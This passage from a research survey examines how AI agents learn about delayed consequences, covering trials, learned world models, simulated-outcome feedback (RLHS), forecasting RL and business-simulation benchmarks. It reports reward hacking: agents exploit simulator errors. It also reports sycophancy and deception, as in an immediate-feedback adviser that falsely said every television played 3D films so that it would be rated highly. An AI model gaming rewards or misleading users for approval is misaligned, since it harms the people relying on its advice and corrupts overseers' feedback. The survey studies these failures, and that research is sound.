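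*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers track changes in users over many sessions and use those changes as rewards or limits in training. For example, ten mentions of depressive thoughts in one conversation may reflect curiosity, while one a week for ten weeks may indicate a growing problem. The paper doesn't test the proposal. Tracking would show that a user had changed, but the developer would still need a comparison to know whether the model was responsible.

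Trials could provide that comparison, but only for a few behaviours at a time. Ibrahim and colleagues compared whole styles of conversation, so their result can't show which of an AI's many replies caused the harm. Testing another style would take several hundred more people and another three weeks. Trials of this size also miss rare, severe harms. If none of the roughly 340 people in one of the four groups had a mental health crisis, that would rule out only rates above about 0.9%. Researchers also can't ethically expose people to an AI that they expect to cause such a crisis.

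### Harms to people who never used the AI

Anderson and colleagues point out that developers mostly measure each user's satisfaction and seldom measure effects on anyone else. Someone may be pleased with flattering advice about a quarrel while a friend bears the consequences. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the agreeable AI's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other versions' advice, but they surveyed only the users.

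Surveying friends as well would create a new difficulty. If a user's friends are in the control group, the AI affects both groups, and the difference between them understates the harm. Researchers can avoid this by assigning whole schools or workplaces instead of individuals, but people in the same place tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less information. For groups of m people whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ within each group, the number of people needed grows by a factor of

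1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 people per school and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, and the 390 people per group become about 1,350.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes such a design to test whether workers who rely on an automated checking tool lose the ability to check things themselves. Every team would eventually get the tool, in random order and in clusters that limit how much teams influence each other. Researchers could then compare teams that already had the tool with teams still waiting for it, to separate lost skill from changes that affected everyone.

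The comparison lasts only until the last team gets the tool, so a one-year rollout would not reveal a harm that takes five years to develop. And if hundreds of millions of people start using an assistant within a few months, and their expectations of friends or colleagues change as a result, even people who never use it will feel the effects, leaving researchers with no unaffected group for comparison.

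## Can simulations or past events replace waiting for the outcome?

The 15,600 inspection trials would take one agent nearly 43 years. A simulator that could run 200 days of a machine's life in one second would finish them in a little over four hours, without breaking any real machines. Researchers call such a simulator a world model. Programmers write some world models by hand and train others on recorded experience to predict how a situation changes after an action. Past events also avoid the wait because their outcomes are already known.

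### Faster trials, but no new facts

A simulator can produce rare conditions on demand. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a language model that imitates seven kinds of software environment, including a command line, a web browser and an Android phone. In one example, the team tells it to imitate a computer with only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, so that a large installation downloads normally and then fails while unpacking. An agent can practise recovering from this as often as its developers like, and can also practise operations that nobody could undo on a real system.

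A programmed simulator can also run the same machine twice with the same random numbers, once with an inspection and once without, which shows both potential outcomes. Failures that happen in both runs cancel out when the runs are compared. This halves the number of trials needed, as a record of every power surge would.

But these runs contain no new information about real machines. If the programmer left out the link between inspections and failures, skipping will look better however many trials the agent runs. A simulator learned from too few real trials has the same problem. With 1,000 real trials of each option, there is roughly a 22% chance that the records contain at least as many failures after inspections as after skips. A million simulated trials would then closely reproduce that sampling error.

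A simulator can combine links that people learned separately, such as the effect of skipping maintenance on wear and the effect of wear on failure. It could then predict a kind of failure that nobody has yet seen in use. But like a surrogate, it will understate the risk if skipping maintenance also does damage that neither link covers.

### Errors that grow, and agents that find them

A learned simulator usually predicts one step at a time and uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. If each simulated day has a 1% chance of an error that matters, only 13% of 200-day runs avoid one. With a 0.1% chance per day, 82% do.

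Training makes this worse because it changes which situations the agent encounters. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits. The agent may also learn to seek out the simulator's mistakes, since an action that works only in the simulator earns as much simulated reward as one that also works in reality.

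A simulator can be accurate by ordinary measures and still favor the wrong decision. Suppose it gives machines a 0.1% chance of failure whether or not the agent inspects them. That is correct for inspected machines, but the true chance for uninspected machines is 0.3%. The error is only 0.2 percentage points, yet skipping inspection is 1 unit better than inspecting in the simulator and 1 unit worse in reality.

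*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable when this kind of reversal occurs, that is, when the model ranks two policies in the opposite order to their real returns. The paper proves that almost every imperfect model is exploitable when the agent can adjust its action probabilities freely. The exceptions are models in which every policy earns the same return and models that happen to rank all policies correctly. The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some small change raises the simulated return and lowers the real one, the policies before and after it are a reversed pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two rankings must be identical. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not avoid the problem.

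This theorem covers reversals of any size, including trivial ones. A second result limits how large they can be. Let δ be the most by which the model can misjudge the probability of any event at the next step, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The model and reality cannot disagree about two policies by more than ε in both directions as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

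H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

When a model's error δ is small, the longest effective horizon over which it can rule out reversals of more than ε is roughly √(ε/δ). To rule out reversals of more than 1 unit over 10 steps, δ can be at most about 1.2%. Over 100 steps, it can be only about 0.01%, so a horizon ten times as long requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. The formula describes the worst case and assumes a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. An actual model may do much better.

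### Policies that transfer to real tasks

Learned simulators have become useful for training robots. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the video a robot's camera would record after each action. A second network classifies the video as showing success or failure at the task, and the robot's policy trains on those labels with GRPO.

In one case, the model predicted a successful grasp, but the real robot failed when it made the same movements. Visual error also grew with the length of the video, rising on a standard measure from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512.

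They therefore start many simulated attempts near the point where the current policy tends to fail, which leaves fewer steps to predict. Partway through training, they also collect new episodes from the improved policy and use them to correct the simulator. They tested the policies on two physical robots, on three tasks each, with 30 trials per task. The table gives average success rates as percentages. WMPO is an earlier method that also trains inside a learned video model.

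| Robot | Before training | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Emika Panda | 51.1 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| AgileX Piper | 15.5 | 18.9 | 28.9 |

The gain on the first robot is clear. The second robot succeeded about 12 more times in 90 trials and still failed most of the time.

Another test, on the simulated robot tasks of the LIBERO benchmark, allowed each training method 2,500 episodes per group of ten tasks. The starting policy succeeded 40.5% of the time. Training it directly on those episodes raised the rate to 44.6%, while using them to build a world model and training the policy inside it raised the rate to 69.5%. A world model lets the agent practise many times using a limited set of episodes, which matters most when real episodes are hard to collect.

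Training in an accurate simulator still works better than training in a learned world model. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), policies trained in learned world models improved on their starting point but did worse than policies trained in the benchmark's own simulator. On a real robot, two of the policies trained in world models completed 25% and 30% of the stages of a bottle-lifting task, compared with 10% before that training. *HaWMPO* (2026) penalises stretches of simulated video that look badly wrong, to limit the damage from false predictions.

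Language-model agents can train in a similar way. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) simulated websites with a language model, which looked up similar recorded episodes before predicting what the site would show after each click, and judged at the end whether the task had succeeded. Where training in the real environment was possible but resource-intensive, agents trained only in the simulation did about as well as agents trained with GRPO in the real environment. Agents trained first in the simulation and then in the real environment did over 40% better than agents trained only in the real one, and used less than a tenth as much real data.

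Chen and colleagues argue that a training environment doesn't need to be perfectly realistic, as long as its experiences are varied, informative and causally sound. Their results support this for web tasks, where the records show within minutes what each click does. If a consequence takes 200 days to appear, the records used to build the simulator would have to cover 200 days, as would any new episodes used to correct it.

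### Showing raters a simulated outcome

Simulation can also change how people judge advice. Developers often train assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare answers and training favours the ones they prefer. A rater who judges advice immediately has to guess its outcome, and the advice itself can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens if raters see a simulated outcome before judging.

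The experiments used three settings in which a chatbot advises a customer: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and an online course platform. The chatbot knows the features of three options, and the customer has to ask about them. In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television that can play 3D films. The chatbot knows that two models can play them, but has no information on whether the third, priced at $953, can. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that all three could, and the customer bought the $953 model. A chatbot trained with simulated outcomes said that the third model's 3D capability was unspecified and recommended a suitable model for $1,475.

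The customer's true utility is −1 for a purchase that lacks the required feature and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1. Liang and colleagues rescaled satisfaction ratings from 1 to 5 to between −1 and 1.

The advisers were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and the rater and simulated the outcome. It compared pairs of conversations to produce 10,000 training examples for each setting. Raters in the simulated-outcome condition were told whether the item they had bought met their requirement. The table shows the marketplace results for Llama-2-7B under two training methods. PPO trains a model to predict the ratings and uses its predictions as the reward, while DPO trains the adviser directly on the comparisons.

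| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | +0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell to −0.71, which means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. Nearly all of them still rated the conversation highly. The restaurant and course settings showed the same pattern with Llama-3-8B. With simulated outcomes, utility rose instead, but only to +0.18, which is not much better than buying nothing.

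Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people and ten shopping scenarios. Half consulted an adviser trained on immediate feedback, and half consulted one trained with simulated outcomes. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the item met their requirement.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
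| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better adviser. The study lasted about five minutes and used prewritten chatbot replies and hypothetical purchases.

The benefit extended beyond shopping. On four tests of how often a model makes things up, where higher scores are better, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with simulated outcomes.

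### How wrong can the simulated outcome be?

Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the outcomes come from the adviser's own imperfect world model. The simulation runs without access to the conversation, so the adviser can't change the simulated outcome by raising a rater's hopes and gains nothing from doing so. To test this, they had Llama-2-7B simulate the outcomes for its own training. Utility under PPO was +0.12, compared with +0.18 when the larger model simulated the outcomes and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

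This is real evidence, but for an easy case. The simulated outcome was whether a product had a certain feature, which is usually clear from the hidden product description. The model did not have to predict how anything would change over time.

The argument also applies only to some kinds of error. If the simulator gives the wrong result 20% of the time for every product, suitable products appear suitable 80% of the time and unsuitable ones 20% of the time. The difference shrinks from 100 percentage points to 60, which slows learning, but honest advice still gets better ratings.

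Suppose the simulator is right about most televisions but always reports that one brand has the required feature, whether or not it does. The adviser can get good ratings by steering customers towards that brand. Its advice influences which product the customer buys, and therefore which outcome the simulator has to predict, so it can exploit the error without using its words to influence the simulation itself. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes this kind of exploitation. An adviser on machine maintenance could similarly get good ratings for recommending skipped inspections if its simulator left out the risk of skipping them.

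Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from showing raters only the first N steps of what follows. If r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

The bound shrinks as N grows, which supports showing raters more of the future. But it covers only the error from stopping early, not the error from a simulator that predicts the wrong future.

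One failure occurred even in this simple simulation. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the adviser said that only a $950 model was suitable, although a $770 model also had them. The rater learned only about the model the customer had bought, and so didn't find out about the cheaper one. As with bail decisions, the outcome of the option not chosen was missing. When raters had full information about the options, satisfaction matched true utility more closely.

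Raters would also need more than one simulated outcome per conversation to judge rare harms. Even a perfect simulator would show a failure after only three in every 1,000 skipped inspections, so a rater who saw one outcome would nearly always approve of skipping. Developers could instead run the simulation thousands of times and show the rater the failure rates. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes with many stages and complicated causes would need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

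### Training on events that have already happened

A five-year-old maintenance record already includes any failure that came 200 days later. A model can use the record up to a certain date to forecast what happened next, and the forecast can be scored immediately. Researchers have tried this on a large scale with news events.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. For each question, they picked a random date on which it was still open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned about the question and gave a probability p. Its reward was

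−(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The squared error is called the Brier score, and lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The model had 14 billion parameters. In a second experiment, Turtel and colleagues added about 100,000 automatically generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question. They measured calibration error by grouping forecasts of similar probability and comparing each group's average forecast with the share of its events that happened.

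Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used a similar approach with 5,120 questions generated from news articles and Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. A separate model with access to later news determined what had happened. One of their tests used 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

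| Test | Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket (1,265 questions) | 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| | 14B model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| | OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| | Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| Metaculus (293 questions) | Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| | Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| | Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 |

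In both cases, training on known outcomes made a small model more accurate than a much larger one. On a second test of 500 generated questions, the training cut Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.243 to 0.198 and its calibration error from 0.173 to 0.060. In the first comparison, the market was still far more accurate than any model.

The first team also simulated a one-share bet on every question. The trained model's bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52, while o1's bets made $39. Nearly all of the trained model's profit came from questions where the market price implied an uncertain outcome. When the price implied that one outcome was very likely, the model did no better than chance at betting against it.

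These results come from people with a commercial interest in the method. Three of the 2025 paper's five authors and all four *Future-as-Label* authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary system for generating such questions produced the additional training data in the 2025 paper. The *Future-as-Label* team has published its training data and model, so others can check the results.

The first paper also found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes problems here, as it does with rare machine failures. The division reduces the large penalty for a confident mistake, and the model became overconfident. About 39% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with about 8% without the division. Many of those extreme forecasts from the overconfident model were exactly 0 or 1.

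A good average score is weak evidence that a model predicts rare events accurately. If a machine's true failure risk is 0.3% and a model predicts 0.1%, its expected Brier score is worse by only (0.003 − 0.001)², or 0.000004. That is a three-thousandth of the gap between o1 and the trained model, but the underestimate is enough to make skipping the inspection look like the right choice.

### Keeping later knowledge out

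When a model trains on past events, the answers can leak to it by accident. If its pretraining data extends beyond an election, it may have already learned who won. Text that appears to predate an event can also reveal the outcome if a news article has the wrong date or a website has updated an old page. The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose someone collects settled questions in June, including whether a minister will resign before December. That question can be settled by June only if the minister has already resigned, so the answer is always yes.

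Turtel and colleagues took several precautions in their 2025 test. Every forecast date came after the last training question had resolved. They kept only questions originally due to close before they assembled the data, which removes the problem with the minister. They also had another model, OpenAI's o3, look for headlines that revealed something nobody should have known yet, and dropped the affected questions. *Future-as-Label* uses only training events that resolved after the base model's knowledge cutoff.

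Training can also leak information. The 2025 team showed the model each question once, in date order, because on a second pass it would already have learned from later events. A model rewarded in November for predicting an election winner could use that knowledge on a question from October, and so appear to forecast better without having improved. Preventing this leak rules out the usual practice of going through a small dataset several times.

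Waiting for live events avoids most of these problems. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects questions from 72 websites every day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. At 8 p.m., an agent searches the web and forecasts 500 events due to resolve the next day. The system stores each attempt, and the following evening it looks up the outcomes, calculates the same squared-error reward and updates the model with GRPO.

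The researchers trained three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days and tested the version of each saved after each day on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day. The researchers list affiliations with Chinese universities and the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, which funded the work. They list no company affiliations.

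The agents could also look up betting markets during their searches, so they may have learned, in part, to find and copy good forecasts. Han and colleagues say this needs further study.

The system discarded about 36% of the questions because their outcomes weren't available at the scheduled time. This is reasonable for temperatures and football scores, but it could cause a serious bias when forecasting harms. If a day without accidents is recorded by the next evening but an accident takes a week to confirm, the agent will train mostly on days when nothing went wrong. Han and colleagues name longer delays as an open problem. Their system could store forecasts for 200 days instead of one, but the first update would then come on day 200.

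### Forecasting an event and choosing an action

*Future-as-Label* describes its outcomes as independent of the model. A forecast about the weather in Dallas, for example, doesn't change the weather. This makes credit assignment much easier, because once the event resolves, the score of every possible forecast is known. If the model forecast 70% and the event happened, its reward was −0.09, and a forecast of 90% would have earned −0.01. An agent that skips an inspection, however, doesn't learn what reward the inspection would have earned.

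Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can give bad advice. Suppose one machine in ten is worn. Worn machines fail 1.65% of the time without an inspection and 0.55% with one, while sound machines fail 0.15% and 0.05% of the time. Inspection therefore cuts every machine's risk by two-thirds, and the overall failure rate would be 0.3% if no machines were inspected and 0.1% if all were. But the operators can see the wear, and they inspect 90% of the worn machines and only 10% of the sound ones.

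In the operators' records, inspected machines fail 0.30% of the time and the others 0.17%. A model trained on the inspection log but not on wear data will learn these rates. Its forecasts will be correct on average as long as the operators keep inspecting machines the way they do now. An agent that used these forecasts to decide whether to inspect would act as if inspections nearly doubled the risk of failure.

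Acting on a forecast can also make it look wrong. If a model gives a cracked machine a 30% chance of failure and the operators repair it, the machine may survive. The model then receives a reward of −0.09, while a forecast of zero would have received a perfect score. Training on such records would discourage useful warnings unless the records also showed whether anyone had acted on the forecast. A related problem in economics is the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that a policy based on past patterns can fail because people adapt to the policy.

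Past records also can't show the outcomes of actions that nobody has taken. A model can learn about elections and court cases from old news, but old news contains no record of what happens five years after a company hands its maintenance decisions to AI agents.

A model can learn the effects of actions from data produced by people or agents who tried them. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to predict the results of proposed AI research experiments from records of earlier ones. The system then runs a few of the proposals with the highest predicted results and adds their real results to the records. These proposals are the most likely to be overrated, so running them tests the model's predictions where an agent would otherwise exploit its mistakes.

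Past randomised trials would be better for this purpose than ordinary records. In a randomised trial of inspections, wear would not affect which machines were inspected, so a model that learned to forecast the results would also learn the effect of inspection.

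## Do current AI agents act on delayed consequences, and does training help?

Companies increasingly give agents continuing jobs, such as buying stock, in which a decision made today affects sales weeks later. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) tested agents on such a job in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*. Their simulator, SMB Bench, puts a language model in charge of buying fresh produce for a wholesaler over 90 days.

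### Ninety days of buying produce

The wholesaler sells 18 to 20 products to walk-in shoppers and to six regular customers, all restaurants or caterers. Every morning the agent starts a new conversation, with a notebook as its only memory of earlier days. It searches the sales records, compares suppliers' offers and places orders. If stock runs short for a regular customer, the wholesaler can deliver less than ordered and pay 5% compensation on the missing goods. The agent can also protect a customer, in which case the simulator buys whatever is missing at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

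Suppose a wholesaler buys a case for $10 and sells it to a restaurant for $15. If the case is missing, buying a replacement locally costs about $25, a loss of $10, while leaving it out costs 75 cents. Delivering short therefore saves $9.25 that day. But after three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short, the wholesaler loses two-thirds of the customer's orders. If the restaurant used to take ten cases a day, the wholesaler loses about $33 of margin every day.

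Each of the six businesses comes in three versions. Short deliveries don't affect later orders in the normal version, but they do in the customer-loss version. The supplier-shock version adds a second problem from day 21, when the cheapest supplier starts to deliver late and cancel orders much more often. On the first morning the agent sees the same information in all three versions, so it can't tell which one it is in. The researchers can also restore any morning and rerun the rest of the quarter with different orders, to test whether an action the agent missed would have helped.

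### Most models earned less than a fixed rule

The researchers ran 16 models through 859 quarters. For comparison, they wrote a fixed rule that always orders enough to fill expected demand plus a buffer of a day and a half, and a scripted expert that protects every customer from the first day. The table shows average profit per quarter, in dollars, for the rule and seven of the models. "Changed" combines the customer-loss and supplier-shock versions.

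| Buyer | Normal | Changed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 10,145 | 6,551 | 7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 9,346 | 6,881 | 7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 12,545 | 4,640 | 7,275 |
| Fixed rule | 10,051 | 4,592 | 6,412 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10,331 | 2,941 | 5,404 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9,401 | −3,340 | 907 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7,745 | −8,426 | −3,036 |
| Grok 4.7 | 5,711 | −9,939 | −4,722 |

Only the top three models beat the fixed rule, and none came close to the scripted expert's $10,795. Claude Opus 5.5 earned almost as much as the rule in normal quarters but about $7,900 less in changed ones, so buying well in normal quarters was not enough to beat the rule.

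The fixed rule does not account for customer loss. It does well largely because it buys enough produce to deliver most orders in full. In a closer analysis of nine models, all bought less produce than the rule, by 5% to 42%, and each earned less in the quarters when it bought less.

### Writing down the cause and acting on it

That analysis covered 323 quarters in which short deliveries reduced later orders. In 69 of them (21.4%), the agent wrote that its own short deliveries had caused customers to order less. In 12 of those 69 (3.7% of the 323), it then protected all six customers within three days.

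The 21.4% figure understates how well some agents coped, because an agent that delivers everything from the start has no falling orders to explain. In its customer-loss quarters, Gemini 4 Argon was protecting every customer by day 14, and GPT-6 Astra over 90% of its customers' product lines. But four of the nine models had protected less than 5% of product lines by day 14, and none of those four averaged more than 12% by day 88.

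In one run, Gemini 4 Argon responded well. It protected two customers on day 2, which in effect set up a small experiment. By day 10 it could see that those two were ordering as much as ever while the other four had cut their orders by 40–50%, and it protected the other four that morning.

Grok 4.7 wrote down the link between short deliveries and lower demand in 26 quarters but never protected all its customers within three days. In one pair of runs, it decided in both the normal and customer-loss versions of a business to leave protection off until it saw evidence that short deliveries reduced demand. This was harmless in the normal version, but in the customer-loss version, unprotected customers' orders fell to between 11% and 20% of their usual level. On the last day, the agent's notes still listed the effect as unverified.

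Bansal and colleagues compared how much protection rose between day 14 and day 88 in customer-loss quarters and in normal ones, to separate real responses from general drift. Across the nine models, the rise was only 1.5 percentage points larger in customer-loss quarters, and chance could explain each model's difference. However, with only 18 quarters of each kind per model, the test could miss a fairly large effect. Claude Fable 5.2, which was not among the nine, had a difference of 20 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 44.

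Agents also failed to act on simpler conclusions. In 136 cases, an agent wrote down a demand forecast for a product, and in 107 of them it then stocked less than 60% of that amount. After weeks with frequent empty shelves, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol noted 50 times that they needed more stock but raised their orders in only eight cases. When the researchers replayed those episodes with the orders described in the notes, the quarterly result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

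Written records don't always show what a model has noticed. The two OpenAI models explained 91 decisions to hold back orders in their notebooks, but the reasoning summaries OpenAI provides contain no explanation for any of them. Some agents may therefore have understood the effect without recording it. The low levels of protection are stronger evidence because they don't depend on written records.

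### Training from archived mornings

Bansal and colleagues then tried to train a smaller open model, and their first two attempts failed. They began with a single daily decision, how many onions to order, and rewarded the model for beating the fixed rule that morning. The daily score, a surrogate for long-term profit, rose, but profit over 90 days fell. Products share delivery trucks, storage space and cash, so a better onion order could hurt the rest of the business.

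Next, they trained a model to copy 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable quarters on four of the businesses. The model became much better at predicting the next action in such records. But when it took over from day 60 in 24 test quarters, it never beat the original run. It broke down in 17 of them, mostly because of badly formed commands. One likely reason is that the records contained the stronger models' actions without the private reasoning behind them.

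The method that worked used the old quarters as starting points. The researchers picked a morning between day 60 and day 85, restored it, and had Qwen3.8-27B finish the quarter four times. All four attempts had the same history and faced the same chance events as the original run. An attempt scored R = 1 if it ended with more profit than the original run and 0 if it didn't. Its advantage was

A = (R − R̄) / R̄

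where R̄ is the average score of the four. If one attempt wins, it gets +3 and the others get −1. As in GRPO, the advantage applies to every token, and only groups with mixed scores teach anything. Training used only 64 attempts in 16 groups, eight of which had mixed results.

The attempts ran for 5 to 30 days, which is too short to show the full cost of losing a customer, so the final score subtracts an estimate of the orders that customers will withhold over the next 28 days. This estimate works like a value function at the end of an n-step return, except that the simulator's rules for how customers react were already known.

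The researchers also tried a reward measured in dollars, which counted a breakdown as a loss of about $65,000. When one attempt in a group broke down, the other three got an advantage of about +15, even if they finished thousands of dollars behind the original run. On the same starting mornings, 69% of attempts reached the end of the quarter, compared with 94% under the win-or-lose score.

The win-or-lose score avoids this by ignoring the size of a loss, which would be dangerous when harms are rare. In the machine example, an agent that skips the inspection would win 998 of 1,000 matched runs against one that inspects, so training on this score would teach an agent to skip it.

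### What the training changed

The researchers kept one business for a final test and ran the model there for 12 quarters before training and 12 after:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Quarters with every customer protected from the first day | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Times the agent withdrew protection, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with a loss of more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
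| Recognised the effect of empty shelves on sales records | 84.7% | 85.6% |

The trained model protected customers much more consistently, but it was barely better at recognising that sales records understate demand when shelves are empty. Its average profit was $1,489 higher, with a standard error of $1,133, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The fall in large losses is also weak evidence that training helped. If training made no difference and four bad quarters were spread at random among the 24, at least three would be in the untrained group about 30% of the time.

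One quarter also accounts for much of the untrained model's inconsistency. After a partly short delivery, a customer placed a normal order for onions, and the model wrongly concluded that short deliveries did no harm. It withdrew protection 31 times in two days, close to half of all its reversals in the test, and lost $13,913 over the quarter.

Both versions of the model had a rule in their instructions to protect every customer from the first day, which the researchers had worked out from the records of other businesses. Neither version therefore had to discover that short deliveries drive customers away. Even the untrained model made no short deliveries in the four customer-loss quarters. The experiment is evidence that training can make an agent stick to a precaution, but not that it can teach an agent to find the delayed effect for itself.

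The results were less favourable on another business, which the researchers used for development. The trained model averaged $2,419 and the untrained one $1,216, but the trained model was ahead only because one untrained run broke down and was counted as a $25,000 loss. Among completed quarters, the untrained model did better, averaging $3,279. The untrained model also came first under the selection rule the researchers had declared, and they took both models to the final test.

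Taking a precaution in every quarter can also lower profit when it isn't needed. On the development business, the researchers replaced an instruction to protect customers unless it was clearly uneconomic with one to protect them always, and added a limit on stock. Average profit rose by $10,616 in customer-loss quarters and fell by $9,346 in normal ones. These averages come from a handful of quarters, but they suggest how much an agent could gain by working out which kind of quarter it was in.

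### Why protecting customers still lost money

The trained model protected its customers but lost money in 11 of its 12 test quarters. It spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency local purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. About 90% of the trained model's emergency spending was on goods it could have bought earlier from a supplier, at the normal price and on credit.

The agent's stock lasted 0.89 days on average, while suppliers took 1.32 days to deliver. The researchers' limit on stock probably helped keep it this low. They told the agent to hold no more than it could sell before the shelf price dropped, which happened after two days for 12 of the 20 products. But those products stayed fresh for at least a week, and regular customers paid a fixed price anyway.

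Emergency purchases also used up the cash needed for later ones. In five of the 12 quarters, protection was switched on but failed at some point because there was no money left. In the supplier-shock quarters, the agent noted that its main supplier was cancelling 15–20% of orders, yet that supplier's share of the agent's orders rose from 67% to 75%. The reliable alternatives took two days to deliver, so switching to them would have required planning further ahead.

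### Do agents fail to notice or fail to act?

Most tests of long-running agents score only the final result, so they can't show whether agents act on delayed consequences. *Vending-Bench* (2025), an early example, had models run a simulated vending machine and found that their performance often deteriorated over time even though each task was simple. Models have improved a great deal since. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts a simulated year and starts with $500, GPT-6 Astra finishes with an average of $15,515. But the final balance doesn't show whether an agent overlooked a problem or saw it and did nothing. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, finds that a single final score becomes less informative for both training and evaluation as tasks get longer.

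*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) separates the two failures most clearly. An agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks while hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, come and go. It has to explain each week's order in writing. The four models tested named 84–88% of the problems, usually in the week they began. Yet two models ended with higher costs than a simple rule that ignored all the warning signs.

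Some agents did too little in response to disruptions, and others did too much. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a blocked port but then stopped ordering by sea because it counted the goods stuck behind the blockage as available stock. DeepSeek V4 Pro responded to a two-week canal closure with costly measures that outlasted the closure.

The 84–88% detection rate in *STOCKTAKE* and the 21.4% in SMB Bench measure different abilities. *STOCKTAKE* describes the possible problems in its instructions, and the agent's orders never cause them. In SMB Bench, the agent has to work out that a problem exists and that its own decisions caused it. Requiring a written explanation every week probably also raises the detection rate in *STOCKTAKE*. Together, the results suggest that agents are good at spotting problems they have been told to expect, and much worse at recognizing that their own decisions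 caused a loss. In both tests, many agents failed to respond well even after a correct diagnosis.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RetailBench*, found a similar gap in a simulated supermarket. A supplier's price is visible immediately, while poor quality shows up later in returns and reviews. Agents chose the cheapest of five suppliers 55.6% of the time and the best one 21.5% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from choosing at random. GPT-5.5 checked nearly all the relevant information before acting but still finished far behind a scripted policy, although that policy could see data hidden from the agents. Weaker models often didn't check the information.

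Delay is only part of the difficulty. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), 16 models ran a software startup for 500 simulated days, and only three ever finished with more cash than they started with. The better models forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately. But when the researchers cut the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested still lost money. Fifty days may be too short for a startup to recover its costs, but the losses also fit the supply problems in SMB Bench, where the agent had to coordinate many decisions at once.

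### Harms that don't reduce profit

The three people who wrote the SMB Bench study all work at Oro AI, the company that built the simulator, and the final test used one simulated business. They have published the run records, so others can check how the 16 models behaved, but it is harder to check whether the results carry over to real companies. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents run real businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses in the first round lost money, and that the model that came first had made no sales. A three-day test favours an agent that spends little, and it ends long before a neglected customer would leave.

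The delayed harm in SMB Bench is also easier to notice than many others. Customer loss is common, begins within days and appears in records that the agent can search. An agent would have far less evidence that a machine fails three times in a thousand.

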